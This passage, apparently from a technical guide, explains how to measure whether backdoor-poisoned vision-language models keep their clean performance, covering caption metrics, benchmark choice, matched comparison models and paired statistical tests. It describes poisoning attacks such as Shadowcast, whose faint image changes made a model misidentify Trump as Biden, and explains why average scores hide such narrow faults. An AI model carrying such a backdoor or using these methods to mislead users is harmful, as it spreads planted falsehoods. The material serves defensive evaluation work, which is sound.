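BLEU-4 calculates the share of the model's n-grams that also appear in a reference, for lengths of one to four words. It takes the geometric mean of these four shares and reduces the result if the caption is shorter than the reference. The geometric mean is close to zero if any of the shares is, and four-word matches are rare when two people describe a scene independently. The length penalty can also be severe. For a 20-word caption and a 100-word reference, it multiplies the score by $e^{1-100/20}$, or about 0.02.

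CIDEr also uses n-grams of one to four words. Its extra weight for distinctive phrases enters in the second of four steps:

1. Count how often each n-gram appears in the model's caption and in each reference caption.
2. Multiply each n-gram's share of its caption by the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose references contain that n-gram. In a set of 5,000 images, a phrase in the references for 50 of them gets a weight of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. A word in the references for 4,900 images gets about 0.02.
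3. Treat the weighted values as a vector and calculate its cosine similarity to the vector for each reference. The similarity is 1 if the captions use the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.
4. Average over the references and over the four n-gram lengths.

For a caption $c$ with references $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and weighted vectors $g^n$, the result is

$$\text{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

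The most common version, CIDEr-D, limits the credit for repeated words, penalizes differences in length and multiplies the result by 10. Papers usually multiply by another 100, so scores can exceed 100. On that scale, a score of 126 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.13.

CIDEr-D's length penalty can reduce a VLM's score to practically zero even when it writes a detailed and entirely accurate paragraph. If the reference has 10 words and the model writes 20, the penalty multiplies the similarity by about 0.25. If the model writes 40 words, the factor is about 0.000004.

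Backdoor papers also report ROUGE-L, METEOR and SPICE. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two captions share in the same order, even with other words in between. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches. SPICE converts each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations, such as "car", "red car" and "car next to tree", and compares the lists. Wang and colleagues consider SPICE more suitable than n-gram overlap for checking whether captioning performance is preserved.

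### Scores that reflect style

*BackdoorVLM* cautions that CIDEr can change substantially with a model's response format and style, and its results for Qwen2.5-VL give an example. Before fine-tuning, the model had a CIDEr score of 37.6 on COCO, far below that of the older LLaVA-1.5. After fine-tuning on partly poisoned data, its CIDEr score rose to about 138, while its VQA score fell from 83.1 to about 81.7. The model probably wrote longer descriptions at first and then learned to write short captions like those in COCO, since such a large improvement in describing photographs would be unlikely alongside a slight decline in answering questions about them.

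This effect could easily hide a real loss. If learning the house style adds 100 points and damage to the model's vision removes 10, the score still rises by 90. Comparing the suspect model with a matched clean model removes much of the problem, because both will have learned the style.

Prompt wording can also change the score. Yuan and colleagues tested the same backdoored LLaVA model with four different prompts. BLEU-4 was 5.63 when the prompt asked for a detailed description and 3.45 when it asked for an "emotionally resonant caption". This 2.18-point difference is about six times the 0.34-point drop caused by the backdoor. An evaluator should set the prompt and the maximum answer length before testing and use them for both the clean and backdoored models.

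Even without an attack, a change in training can affect some caption scores much more than others. Xun and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with their defensive method on clean data and found the following scores on Flickr30k:

| Score | Ordinary fine-tuning | Defensive fine-tuning | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 16.2 | 17.9 | +10% |
| METEOR | 23.5 | 25.4 | +8% |
| ROUGE-L | 43.5 | 45.9 | +6% |
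| SPICE | 17.0 | 19.4 | +14% |
| CIDEr | 36.1 | 54.1 | +50% |

They attribute the gains to better semantic understanding. The rise in SPICE partly supports that explanation, but a 50% rise in CIDEr alongside a 10% rise in BLEU-4 suggests that caption length or phrasing changed too. Reporting only CIDEr would have made the improvement look far larger. Reporting CIDEr, SPICE and average caption length together would make such cases easier to interpret.

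### Scores near their floor

A score that is already close to zero can't fall much, so a small change is weak evidence that clean performance was preserved. Wang and colleagues poisoned the connector of PandaGPT, a model that handles several kinds of input, and report these results on clean inputs. The scores run from 0 to 1, with the change from the original connector in brackets.

| Type of input poisoned | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
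|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.0700 (0.00) | 0.2571 (0.00) | 0.2124 (0.00) |
| Audio | 0.0086 (0.00) | 0.1717 (+0.02) | 0.1862 (0.00) |
| Text | 0.0258 (+0.01) | 0.2430 (+0.07) | 0.2705 (+0.01) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack caused no systematic loss. For audio, BLEU-4 gives almost no support for this conclusion. They round changes to two decimal places, so the original connector could have scored as high as 0.0135, and a fall of more than a third would still appear as 0.00. For images, rounding could hide a fall of only up to about 7%.

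The ROUGE-L and METEOR scores are further from zero and are better evidence of preserved utility. But ROUGE-L for text rose by 0.07, or about 40%, a surprisingly large change for an attack that supposedly left ordinary behaviour unchanged. The training data included 450 clean examples with normal captions, so the connector may have learned to produce more caption-like answers.

SPICE might have helped to settle the question, but Wang and colleagues used it only to compare defences, with the poisoned connector as the starting point. Their results show that a serious change can look small on this scale. Removing 40% of the connector lowered SPICE from 0.185 to 0.165, a drop of only 0.02 in absolute terms but 11% of the original score.

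The MiniGPT-4 results in the supplement by Yuan and colleagues show another floor effect. The clean model's captions had an average BLEU-4 score of 0.04 out of 100, which rose to 3.27 after the token-substitution attack. ROUGE-L rose from 13.78 to 30.84. The training probably made MiniGPT-4's captions closer in length or phrasing to the GPT-4o references. The original BLEU-4 score was too low to reveal any damage, and the increases don't mean that the poisoned model interprets images better.

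Before comparing two models, an evaluator can check how a metric responds to known damage. Blurring the test images or shuffling them among the questions should clearly lower the base model's score. If it doesn't, the metric is unlikely to detect a smaller loss from poisoning.

### Benchmarks differ in sensitivity

Rong and colleagues provide an accidental test of this kind. One of the defences in their comparison, ZIP, processes every image to destroy possible triggers before the VLM receives it, which also removes some legitimate detail. The effect on clean performance varied widely across the four tasks:

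| Task | LLaVA without ZIP | LLaVA with ZIP | InternVL without ZIP | InternVL with ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 71.03 | 36.88 | 48.55 | 29.62 |
| ScienceQA (accuracy) | 91.72 | 79.97 | 91.47 | 70.50 |
| RSVQA (accuracy) | 72.01 | 62.57 | 65.21 | 54.44 |
| IconQA (accuracy) | 80.51 | 77.60 | 89.96 | 86.89 |

IconQA scores fell by only about 3 points for both models, while LLaVA's CIDEr score on Flickr30k fell by almost half. ZIP would have seemed nearly harmless in a study that used only IconQA. Simple diagrams probably survive the loss of fine detail better than photographs do, and a caption has to get many details right at once.

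Guessing also makes benchmarks less sensitive. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions and guesses the rest. With four options per question, it scores 85%. If its knowledge falls to 70%, it scores 77.5%, so a real loss of 10 points appears as 7.5. On yes-or-no questions, the same loss would appear as only 5 points.

### Broad test suites

Broad suites combine questions about many skills, so they can reveal losses that a captioning test would miss. The best-known ones differ mainly in format and difficulty:

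| Suite | Format and size | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| MME | About 2,400 yes-or-no questions in 14 subtasks | Recognition, counting, reading text, simple reasoning |
| MMBench | About 3,000 multiple-choice questions | 20 abilities in perception and reasoning |
| SEED-Bench | About 19,000 multiple-choice questions | 12 kinds of image and video understanding |
| MMMU | About 11,500 questions, mostly multiple choice | University-level problems in 30 subjects |
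| MathVista | About 6,100 problems | Mathematics with charts, diagrams and figures |
| MM-Vet | 218 open questions, with a language model as grader | Combinations of recognition, knowledge, reading, spatial reasoning and arithmetic |
| POPE | About 9,000 yes-or-no questions | Whether a named object is present in a photograph |

Two of these suites have scoring rules that reduce the benefit of guessing. MME has two questions per image and awards extra points if both answers are right. MMBench can repeat a question with its options in a different order and count it as correct only if the model chooses the right answer every time. MMBench's rule also exposes a model that has begun to favour one letter, which can happen after narrow fine-tuning.

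The overall score of a broad suite can hide a large loss in one ability. If a suite weights 20 abilities equally and the model loses 20 points on one, the overall score drops by only one point. The scores for individual abilities are therefore more useful than the overall score, though each is based on fewer questions and varies more by chance.

A VLM can answer some benchmark questions without using the image. A question about the capital of a country shown on a map may have only one plausible option, and an MMMU problem may state everything important in its text. An evaluator can measure this by rerunning the suite with the images removed. Suppose a model scores 75% with the images and 60% without them. Only 15 points depend on vision, so a model that could no longer use images at all would still score about 60%. The questions that the clean model answers correctly only with the image are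 the most informative for detecting visual damage.

Benchmarks can also be contaminated, because most are public and their questions can end up in training data. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer even after losing the skill the question tests. This is more worrying when a model may be poisoned, since an attacker who controls training could add the benchmark's questions to the clean data. A few hundred private questions would guard against that, provided nobody shares them with the model's supplier.

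Easy benchmarks can hide utility loss because a model may keep answering easy questions correctly even after considerable damage. Very hard benchmarks can hide it too, because a small model that already scores near the guessing rate has little room to drop. For a model of about 7 billion parameters, a sensible target is probably questions that the clean model answers correctly 50% to 85% of the time.

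Wrong labels matter less when comparing two models than when measuring one model's absolute performance, because both models lose the same points for correct answers that are marked wrong. They can still distort a comparison if one model has learned the dataset's labeling errors. For example, POPE takes its labels from COCO, whose annotators sometimes overlooked small objects. A model that correctly reports such an object is marked wrong, while one tuned on COCO might have learned to ignore it.

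### A recommended set for each kind of model

A useful set of benchmarks covers the task the fine-tuning was meant to improve, general visual skills it should not have changed, text-only ability, hallucination and long answers. The table lists suggested tests for a general assistant and for an example of a specialised model, which is tuned to answer questions about satellite images. Hidden faults in one concept or in safety behaviour need separate tests.

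| What to test | General assistant | Satellite-image model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned task | Held-out examples from the tuning data, plus VQAv2 | RSVQA, plus private questions about the user's own images |
| General visual skills | GQA, MMBench and MMMU | GQA and MMBench |
| Text-only ability | MMLU and a set of written instructions | The same tests, with fewer questions |
| Hallucination | POPE | Questions in POPE's format about satellite images |
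| Long answers | MM-Vet, plus 200 detailed image descriptions | 200 reports of the kind that users will request |

For a general assistant, VQAv2 makes the results comparable with earlier backdoor studies, and the held-out examples show whether the fine-tuning achieved its purpose. GQA adds questions that need several reasoning steps. MMBench covers many abilities and makes guessing less effective, and MMMU tests whether the model can still combine an image with specialised knowledge. MathVista is worth adding if people will use the assistant for charts or mathematics. SEED-Bench adds less because it overlaps with MMBench, and it would take longer to run.

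The text-only tests check for damage to the language model itself. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and the written instructions show whether the model still follows requirements such as a word limit. These tests can also help check a supplier's claim to have trained only the connector. In designs like LLaVA's, text doesn't pass through the connector, so text-only answers should be identical to the base model's when both run with the same settings and no randomness. A consistent difference would mean that someone had changed another part.

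POPE is a good first test for hallucination because it takes little compute and needs no grader. The evaluator should also record how often the model answers yes, since a model that always does so scores about 50% while wrongly confirming every absent object. POPE can't detect invented colours, numbers or relations, so the evaluator has to check for those in the model's long answers.

Long answers matter because some planted behaviour may hardly appear in short ones. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, the attacker's text appeared in at least 99% of triggered captions but in only 16% to 46% of triggered short answers. Unwanted text on clean inputs could depend on answer length in the same way. A low output limit can also cut off this text. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* stops captions after 30 tokens, which suits COCO but would remove most of a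 detailed description.

N-gram scores are a poor choice for these answers. Instead, a person or a strong VLM should look at the image and mark each statement as right or wrong, without knowing which model wrote it. The evaluator can then report the number of correct statements and the share of false ones. Both are necessary because a damaged model could avoid errors by saying very little.

The specialised model needs a different balance, with the most questions on the task it was tuned for. Private images from the intended use are better than RSVQA alone because they reflect the locations and image quality that users will encounter. GQA and MMBench are included to detect forgetting. Some loss on them may be acceptable in exchange for better results on satellite images, provided that a matched clean model shows the same loss. MMMU is less useful here because a model for satellite images has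 little need for university-level medicine or music theory. POPE's photographs differ too much from satellite images to show whether the model reports roads or buildings that aren't there, so the evaluator needs to write new questions in the same format, with about equal numbers of absent and present objects.

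## Comparing scores and deciding whether a drop is real

When a suspect model and a comparison model score differently on the same benchmarks, the difference can come from the poison, the legitimate fine-tuning or chance. The right comparison model separates the effect of the poison from that of the fine-tuning. Error bars then show how much of the difference could be due to chance, if they account for variation between training runs as well as between test questions.

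### The effects of fine-tuning and of poison

On any benchmark, the change from the base model to the poisoned model is the sum of two parts:

$$S_{\text{poisoned}} - S_{\text{base}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{matched}} - S_{\text{base}})}_{\text{effect of fine-tuning}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{poisoned}} - S_{\text{matched}})}_{\text{effect of poison}},$$

where $S_{\text{matched}}$ is the score of the matched clean model. The parts can have opposite signs, so a total near zero doesn't rule out a loss from the poison. A company deciding whether to replace its current model may care only about the total. *CBV* defines its attacker's goal in terms of the effect of poison, as clean performance comparable to that of a "normally trained model".

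A matched clean model can be trained without the poisoned examples or with each one replaced by its unaltered original. Leaving them out shows what would have happened if the attacker had contributed nothing. Replacing them keeps the amount of data the same, so it isolates the effect of the alteration. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the choice hardly matters. But Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of their 3,000 examples, so leaving out the poisoned ones would also halve the training data.

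### The missing comparison in *BackdoorVLM*

*BackdoorVLM* labels its comparison model "Clean", but this is the base model before any fine-tuning. These are its results for malicious injection at a 1% poisoning rate:

| Model | Training | ASR (%) | CIDEr | VQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None (base model) | – | 106.1 | 76.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Poisoned, small patch | 0.0 | 126.2 | 75.3 |
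| LLaVA-1.5 | Poisoned, rare word | 100.0 | 126.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None (base model) | – | 37.6 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Poisoned, small patch | 0.0 | 138.2 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Poisoned, rare word | 100.0 | 137.8 | 81.7 |

If we treat the models from the failed patch attacks as stand-ins for matched clean models, fine-tuning lowered LLaVA's VQA score by 1.4 points, and the working backdoor lowered it by another 0.1. For Qwen2.5-VL, the drops were 1.3 and 0.1 points. Fine-tuning raised CIDEr by 20.1 points for LLaVA and 100.6 for Qwen2.5-VL, mostly because of caption style. The working backdoors then lowered CIDEr by 0.1 and 0.4 points, respectively.

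The stand-ins also trained on poisoned examples, so this calculation wrongly attributes to fine-tuning any harm caused merely by having those examples in the data. That harm is probably small, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this because neither the main paper nor its supplement includes a model trained on the clean data alone.

One more training run per model, without the poisoned examples, would largely settle whether the poison or the fine-tuning caused the drop. It would use the same 20,000 clean examples, learning rate and two passes through the data, for about 312 updates instead of 316. If LLaVA then scored about 75.2, fine-tuning would explain the whole 1.5-point fall, while a score of about 76.7 would mean the poison explained it.

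In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) do seem to include matched clean models. They fine-tuned four VLMs on 5,000 clean examples, with 250 poisoned ones added for each attack. Their "Clean" scores are identical to their scores at 0% poisoning, so the clean models probably had the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. Their own attack's trigger is a mismatch between question and image, such as a question that mentions a red curtain when the curtain is white. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 VQAv2 questions across 11 attacks, including seven older ones.

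| Model | Clean | Lowest poisoned | Highest poisoned | Attacks that scored below clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 71.45 | 69.40 | 72.40 | 4 of 11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.90 | 66.35 | 68.40 | 5 of 11 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 73.05 | 72.00 | 73.20 | 8 of 11 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.40 | 74.55 | 76.45 | 9 of 11 |

Some poisoned models scored higher than the clean one and others scored lower, which fits the view that poisoning usually does little harm on average. The larger Qwen model looks like an exception, with an average fall of 0.9 points. However, all 11 comparisons use the same clean model, so if that one training run happened to turn out well, every attack would seem to do damage. On GQA, the same clean model beat only six of the 11 poisoned ones.

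Lyu reduced the caption-style problem in another way, by fine-tuning the VLM on clean captions or questions before starting the backdoor training. This fine-tuned model already writes in the expected style, so it is a better comparison than the original release, although it still lacks the additional training that comes with the attack.

### When the clean training data is unavailable

Someone who downloads a finished model often can't train a matched clean version, because the supplier hasn't released the data. The closest substitute is a reference model trained from the same base on similar clean data, with the supplier's settings where known. For a model that reads charts, a public set of chart questions might do. Training two references on different datasets also shows how much the choice of data matters.

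It takes fewer resources to compare sibling checkpoints, which are existing models that other people have fine-tuned from the same base for a similar task. Siblings from unrelated suppliers are safer because two models from one supplier could contain the same poison, and comparing them would then hide its effect.

No substitute justifies a single precise figure, so it is better to report a range. Suppose a suspect model answers 71.0% of chart questions correctly, two references score 71.3% and 72.6%, and a sibling scores 72.0%. The estimated loss from poison is between 0.3 and 1.6 points, assuming the references and sibling are reasonable substitutes. If the base model scores 68.0%, comparing with it alone would suggest a gain of 3 points.

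Comparing against the base model tends to hide losses on the task that the fine-tuning was meant to improve. It also tends to exaggerate losses on general skills, because narrow fine-tuning can erode those skills even without poison.

### How much a score varies by chance

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that users could ask. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error describes how much the score would typically vary from one draw to another. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ right-or-wrong questions, it is

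$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 75% accuracy on 5,000 questions, the standard error is 0.61 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here gives 73.8% to 76.2%. With 100 questions, the standard error would be 4.3 points. VQA scores give partial credit, so their standard error is the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions.

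VQAv2's validation split has about 214,000 questions. If *BackdoorVLM* used all of them, the standard error was only about 0.1 points, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain LLaVA's 1.5-point drop. The drop would be real, but either the poison or the fine-tuning could have caused it.

### Comparing answers question by question

As an illustration, suppose that a matched clean model and a suspect model answer the same 5,000 right-or-wrong questions:

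| | Suspect right | Suspect wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean right | 3,475 | 300 | 3,775 |
| Clean wrong | 225 | 1,000 | 1,225 |
| Total | 3,700 | 1,300 | 5,000 |

Accuracy falls from 75.5% to 74.0%. An unpaired comparison treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. It combines their standard errors into $\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$, or 0.87 points. Dividing the 1.5-point fall by this gives a $z$ of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

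That calculation overstates the uncertainty, because the two models find many of the same questions easy or hard. A paired comparison uses only the change on each question. If the suspect model loses $b$ answers and gains $c$, the fall is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With 300 answers lost and 225 gained, the standard error is 0.46 points and $z$ is about 3.3. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 0.6 to 2.4 points. The same data as before now give strong evidence of a fall.

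McNemar's test applies the same idea without the approximation. If neither model were better, each of the 525 changed answers would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the probability of 300 or more losses would be about 0.0006. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this one-sided version for checking language models after changes that make them more efficient to run. In one of the paper's tests, accuracy fell by only 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions, but the probability of a drop at least that large by chance was about 0.00002.

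The number of changed answers is also worth reporting, because it can be much larger than the net fall in accuracy. In the illustration, the models disagree on 10.5% of the questions, seven times the net fall. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 of them, but in 128 of these the compressed model got a different set of questions right.

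Some answers change even when nobody has altered the model. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%, because rounding errors can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The clean and suspect models should therefore run on the same hardware and software. Running the clean model twice is also a useful check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test, which compares two samples from one model and should find no difference.

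If the VLM's answers will vary randomly in deployment, the evaluator can collect several answers per question and average their scores. Miller advises against reducing the randomness just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour being tested. In his example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

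Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving time by dropping questions whose results rarely change. On one large benchmark, they removed nearly half of the questions and kept at least 85% of the changed answers. Dropping questions is riskier when testing for poisoning, because a planted fault could affect exactly the questions that a clean model always gets right, such as naming the car in a photograph.

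### Several questions about one image

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. VQAv2 has several questions about each photograph, and a model that misreads the photograph may get all of them wrong. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends allows for this by adding up the changes within each image first:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{images}}\Bigl(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}} (d_i - \bar d)\Bigr)^2},$$

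where $d_i$ is the change in score on question $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average change. The correction can be large. For single scores on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

Suppose the 5,000 questions in the illustration come from 1,000 images, with five questions each, and that changes on the same image have a correlation of 0.1. The variance rises by a factor of $1 + (5-1)\times 0.1 = 1.4$. The standard error grows from 0.46 to 0.54 points, and the interval for the fall widens to 0.4–2.6 points.

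McNemar's exact test doesn't account for clusters, but a bootstrap over images does. The evaluator draws 1,000 images at random with replacement, keeps all the questions about each one and recalculates the difference between the models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. The same procedure works for CIDEr, because each model has a separate score on each image. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that provides paired and clustered comparisons for language model evaluations.

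### Variation between training runs

Two fine-tuning runs on identical data usually produce slightly different models, because the order of the examples and LoRA's starting values are random and change with the seed. The intervals above don't account for this variation. They show whether this suspect model is worse than this particular reference, which isn't enough to show that the poison made it worse.

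In the illustration, suppose that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Both models have this uncertainty, so the combined standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.46^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.84 \text{ points}.$$

The interval now runs from a gain of 0.2 points to a drop of 3.2, so there is strong evidence that the suspect model scores lower, but not that the poison caused the drop.

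More training runs can reduce this uncertainty. A customer with only one suspect model can train five clean references and compare the suspect with their average. This narrows the interval to about 0.1 to 2.9 points but doesn't remove the chance variation from the suspect model's own training run. A researcher who controls the attack can also train five poisoned models, which narrows the interval to about 0.4 to 2.6 points. These figures assume that the variation between seeds is known. Estimating it from only five runs makes the intervals somewhat wider.

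Published results give little idea of how large this variation is in poisoned VLMs. Neither *BackdoorVLM* nor Zhong and colleagues put error bars on their clean scores. The closest evidence is in *BackdoorVLM*, which reports two sets of small-patch results at 5% poisoning. Their VQA scores differ by about 0.9 points on average, but this is more likely due to different training settings than to chance.

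Random choices can also decide close comparisons in related work. Singh compared two methods of compressing language models, both of which tune the compression on a random sample of text. Changing only that sample reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 comparisons.

### Testing on several benchmarks

An evaluator who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model is undamaged. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Naming one main benchmark in advance also helps, because it removes the temptation to pick the most striking result afterwards.

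The alternative is to combine all the benchmarks into one test. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. Pooling all the questions works best if the damage is spread across benchmarks, but a large undamaged benchmark can hide a loss on a small one. A test based on the largest standardised drop is better when only one benchmark is affected. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, performs between the other two. The largest drop deserves particular attention when a model may be poisoned, because planted damage can be narrow. The threshold for that test has to account for selecting the worst of several results.

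### Showing that performance is preserved

Two models can differ in performance even when a test finds no significant difference. If the illustration had used 200 questions, the same rates would give 12 answers lost and 9 gained. The fall would still be 1.5 points, but $z$ would be only 0.65. The interval would run from a gain of 3 points to a fall of 6, so serious damage couldn't be ruled out. If a non-significant result counted as proof of preservation, a damaged model would be more likely to pass when tested on fewer questions.

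A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim that performance is preserved. It requires a margin, the largest loss that the evaluator is willing to treat as unimportant, and the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the results. The test starts from the assumption that the suspect model is worse by at least the margin. The model passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. In practice, this means that a one-sided 95% upper bound on the fall must be below the margin:

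$$(\text{observed fall}) + 1.645 \times SE_{\text{paired}} < \text{margin}.$$

For the 5,000 questions, the bound is $1.5 + 1.645 \times 0.46$, or about 2.3 points. This exceeds the 1-point margin, so the model fails. Failing doesn't prove a loss of more than 1 point, because the 95% interval extends down to 0.6. The results support the conclusion that the suspect model scores lower than this reference, but the difference may or may not exceed the margin. If questions are clustered by image, the formula needs the clustered standard error. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a non-inferiority test for such data.

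With a margin of 3 points, the same model would pass despite a statistically significant drop, because a small loss can be both real and acceptable. For example, in *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models showed detectable differences between the languages, but even the largest, at 4.8 points, was well within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

Published margins vary widely. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) gives 2 points as an example for MMLU. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also uses 2 points, because its 2,000 test items can't resolve a smaller difference, and suggests a smaller margin where errors have serious consequences. A 2-point margin would be a weak test for poisoning. LLaVA's 1.5-point fall in *BackdoorVLM* fits within it, so an evaluator could declare performance preserved after a loss as large as any that most of these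 attacks seem to cause. It is better to choose the margin based on how much loss would matter in use, and then find enough questions to test it.

The number of questions depends on how often the models disagree. For a share $p_d$ of changed answers and a margin $m$, Singh gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, p_d}{m^2}.$$

In a non-inferiority test, this many questions give an undamaged model an 80% chance of passing. With 10.5% of answers changed, that means about 6,500 questions for a 1-point margin and about 1,600 for a 2-point margin. If a model has really lost half a point, showing that its loss is below 1 point takes about 26,000 questions. Singh uses the same formula for equivalence tests, which must also rule out a large gain. For those tests, it gives an undamaged model only about a 60% chance of passing, and reaching 80% takes roughly 39% more questions.

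Even a good model can narrowly fail a non-inferiority test if the benchmark has too few questions. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a 3-point margin on 542 programming tasks, and two of its comparisons had p-values of 0.051 after Holm's correction. Those comparisons just missed showing non-inferiority, but that does not show that the compressed models were worse.

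If a model has to pass this test on every benchmark, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because extra benchmarks only make a false pass less likely. But they also make an undamaged model less likely to pass. With five independent benchmarks and an 80% chance of passing each, it would pass all five only about 33% of the time.

### What a report of clean utility should state

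A report should let readers identify the comparison model and repeat the calculation. Singh proposes that reports on compressed models state a margin, a paired test, the share of changed answers and the number of questions required, and that their authors release the result for every question. Poisoned models also need details of the comparison model and the training runs. For the illustration, without clustering, the entries might look like this:

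| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparison model | Matched clean model, trained without the poisoned examples; base model's score also given |
| Training runs | One of each model, so the interval doesn't cover variation between seeds |
| Test conditions | Benchmark version, prompt, answer limit, scoring program, software and hardware |
| Accuracy | 75.5% clean, 74.0% suspect, on 5,000 questions |
| Changed answers | 300 lost, 225 gained |
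| Fall, with paired 95% interval | 1.5 points (0.6 to 2.4) |
| Margin chosen beforehand | 1 point; not met, with an upper bound of 2.3 points |
| Questions required | About 6,500 for this margin, assuming no real loss |
| Other benchmarks | Every result, including unfavourable ones, and the correction for multiple tests |

Singh found that changing the scoring program's rule for extracting answers raised one language model's score on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model's outputs were the same. Releasing the result for every question lets other people check for such problems and run the paired test themselves. They can also sort the lost answers by subject to see whether the 300 losses are scattered across the benchmark or mostly concern one kind of object.

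## Testing for damage that average scores hide

Sorting lost answers by subject exposes a narrow fault only if the benchmark has enough questions about that subject. Most benchmarks have few or none about any particular politician, product or warning light, so a model could be wrong about one of these every time and still have nearly the same average score. Poisoning can also change behaviour that accuracy doesn't measure, such as which requests the model refuses and which private records it can repeat.

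### Wrong about one subject

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024) made VLMs misread ordinary photographs of a chosen subject without any trigger. Each poisoned example paired an image with an accurate description, but changes too faint for a person to notice made the image's features resemble those of the chosen subject. For example, a correctly labeled picture of Joe Biden had features like those of a photograph of Donald Trump. The model learned to connect Trump's features with Biden's name and later misidentified unaltered photographs of Trump.

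The experiments covered four pairs of subjects:

| Ordinary images | What the attacker wants the model to say |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | This is Joe Biden |
| A check-engine light | This is a low-fuel light |
| Hamburgers and fries | This food is healthy and nutritious |
| Children playing video games | This activity is good for physical health |

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,500 clean image descriptions plus between 5 and 200 poisoned ones, then tested it on 200 new photographs of each subject. For the first two pairs, they counted the attack as successful if the model's answer gave the wrong name and not the right one. With 30 poisoned examples, under 1% of the data, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, it succeeded more than 95% of the time for Trump and more than 80% for the warning light.

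GPT-3.5-turbo judged the answers for the other two pairs, since a model can praise a meal in many ways. It agreed with human raters on 99% of the 270 answers they checked for each pair. LLaVA trained only on clean data already described video games as good for physical health for about half of the test images, so a high success rate for that pair overstates the poison's effect.

Utility seemed unaffected, since Xu and colleagues report that the poisoned models scored about as well on GQA and VizWiz as a model trained on clean data. Those benchmarks probably contain very few pictures of Trump or of dashboard lights, so the similar scores are unsurprising. Reading the answers for fluency wouldn't have revealed much either, because human raters found them coherent, and only slightly less relevant to the image in the junk food case.

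*BackdoorVLM* tried to reproduce the effect by making models mistake cars for bananas, but at 1% poisoning the attack succeeded 0.0% of the time on both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. It attributes the failure to the distance between the two categories. The original pairs were much closer: two politicians, two dashboard lights, two kinds of meal and two kinds of children's activity.

Another possible explanation is that clean data counteracted the poison. COCO has many photographs of cars, so the clean examples would have kept training the model to call them cars, whereas the 3,500 descriptions in the original experiment probably included few check-engine lights. The re-test also used fewer optimisation steps on each poisoned image, so it doesn't isolate one cause. But if clean examples of a subject do counteract poisoning, rare subjects are the easiest to corrupt, and benchmarks also cover them least.

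### How a large fault becomes a small drop

Suppose that a share $s$ of a benchmark's questions concern one subject, and that accuracy on those questions falls from $a$ to $a'$. If nothing else changes, the average falls by

$$\Delta = s\,(a - a').$$

If a subject appears in 0.2% of questions and every answer about it becomes wrong, the average score falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the clean model answered 75% of those questions correctly, the fall is 0.15 points. The table shows the same calculation for more common subjects and for a milder fault.

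| Share of questions about the subject | Accuracy falls from 75% to 0% | Accuracy falls from 75% to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.15 points | 0.02 points |
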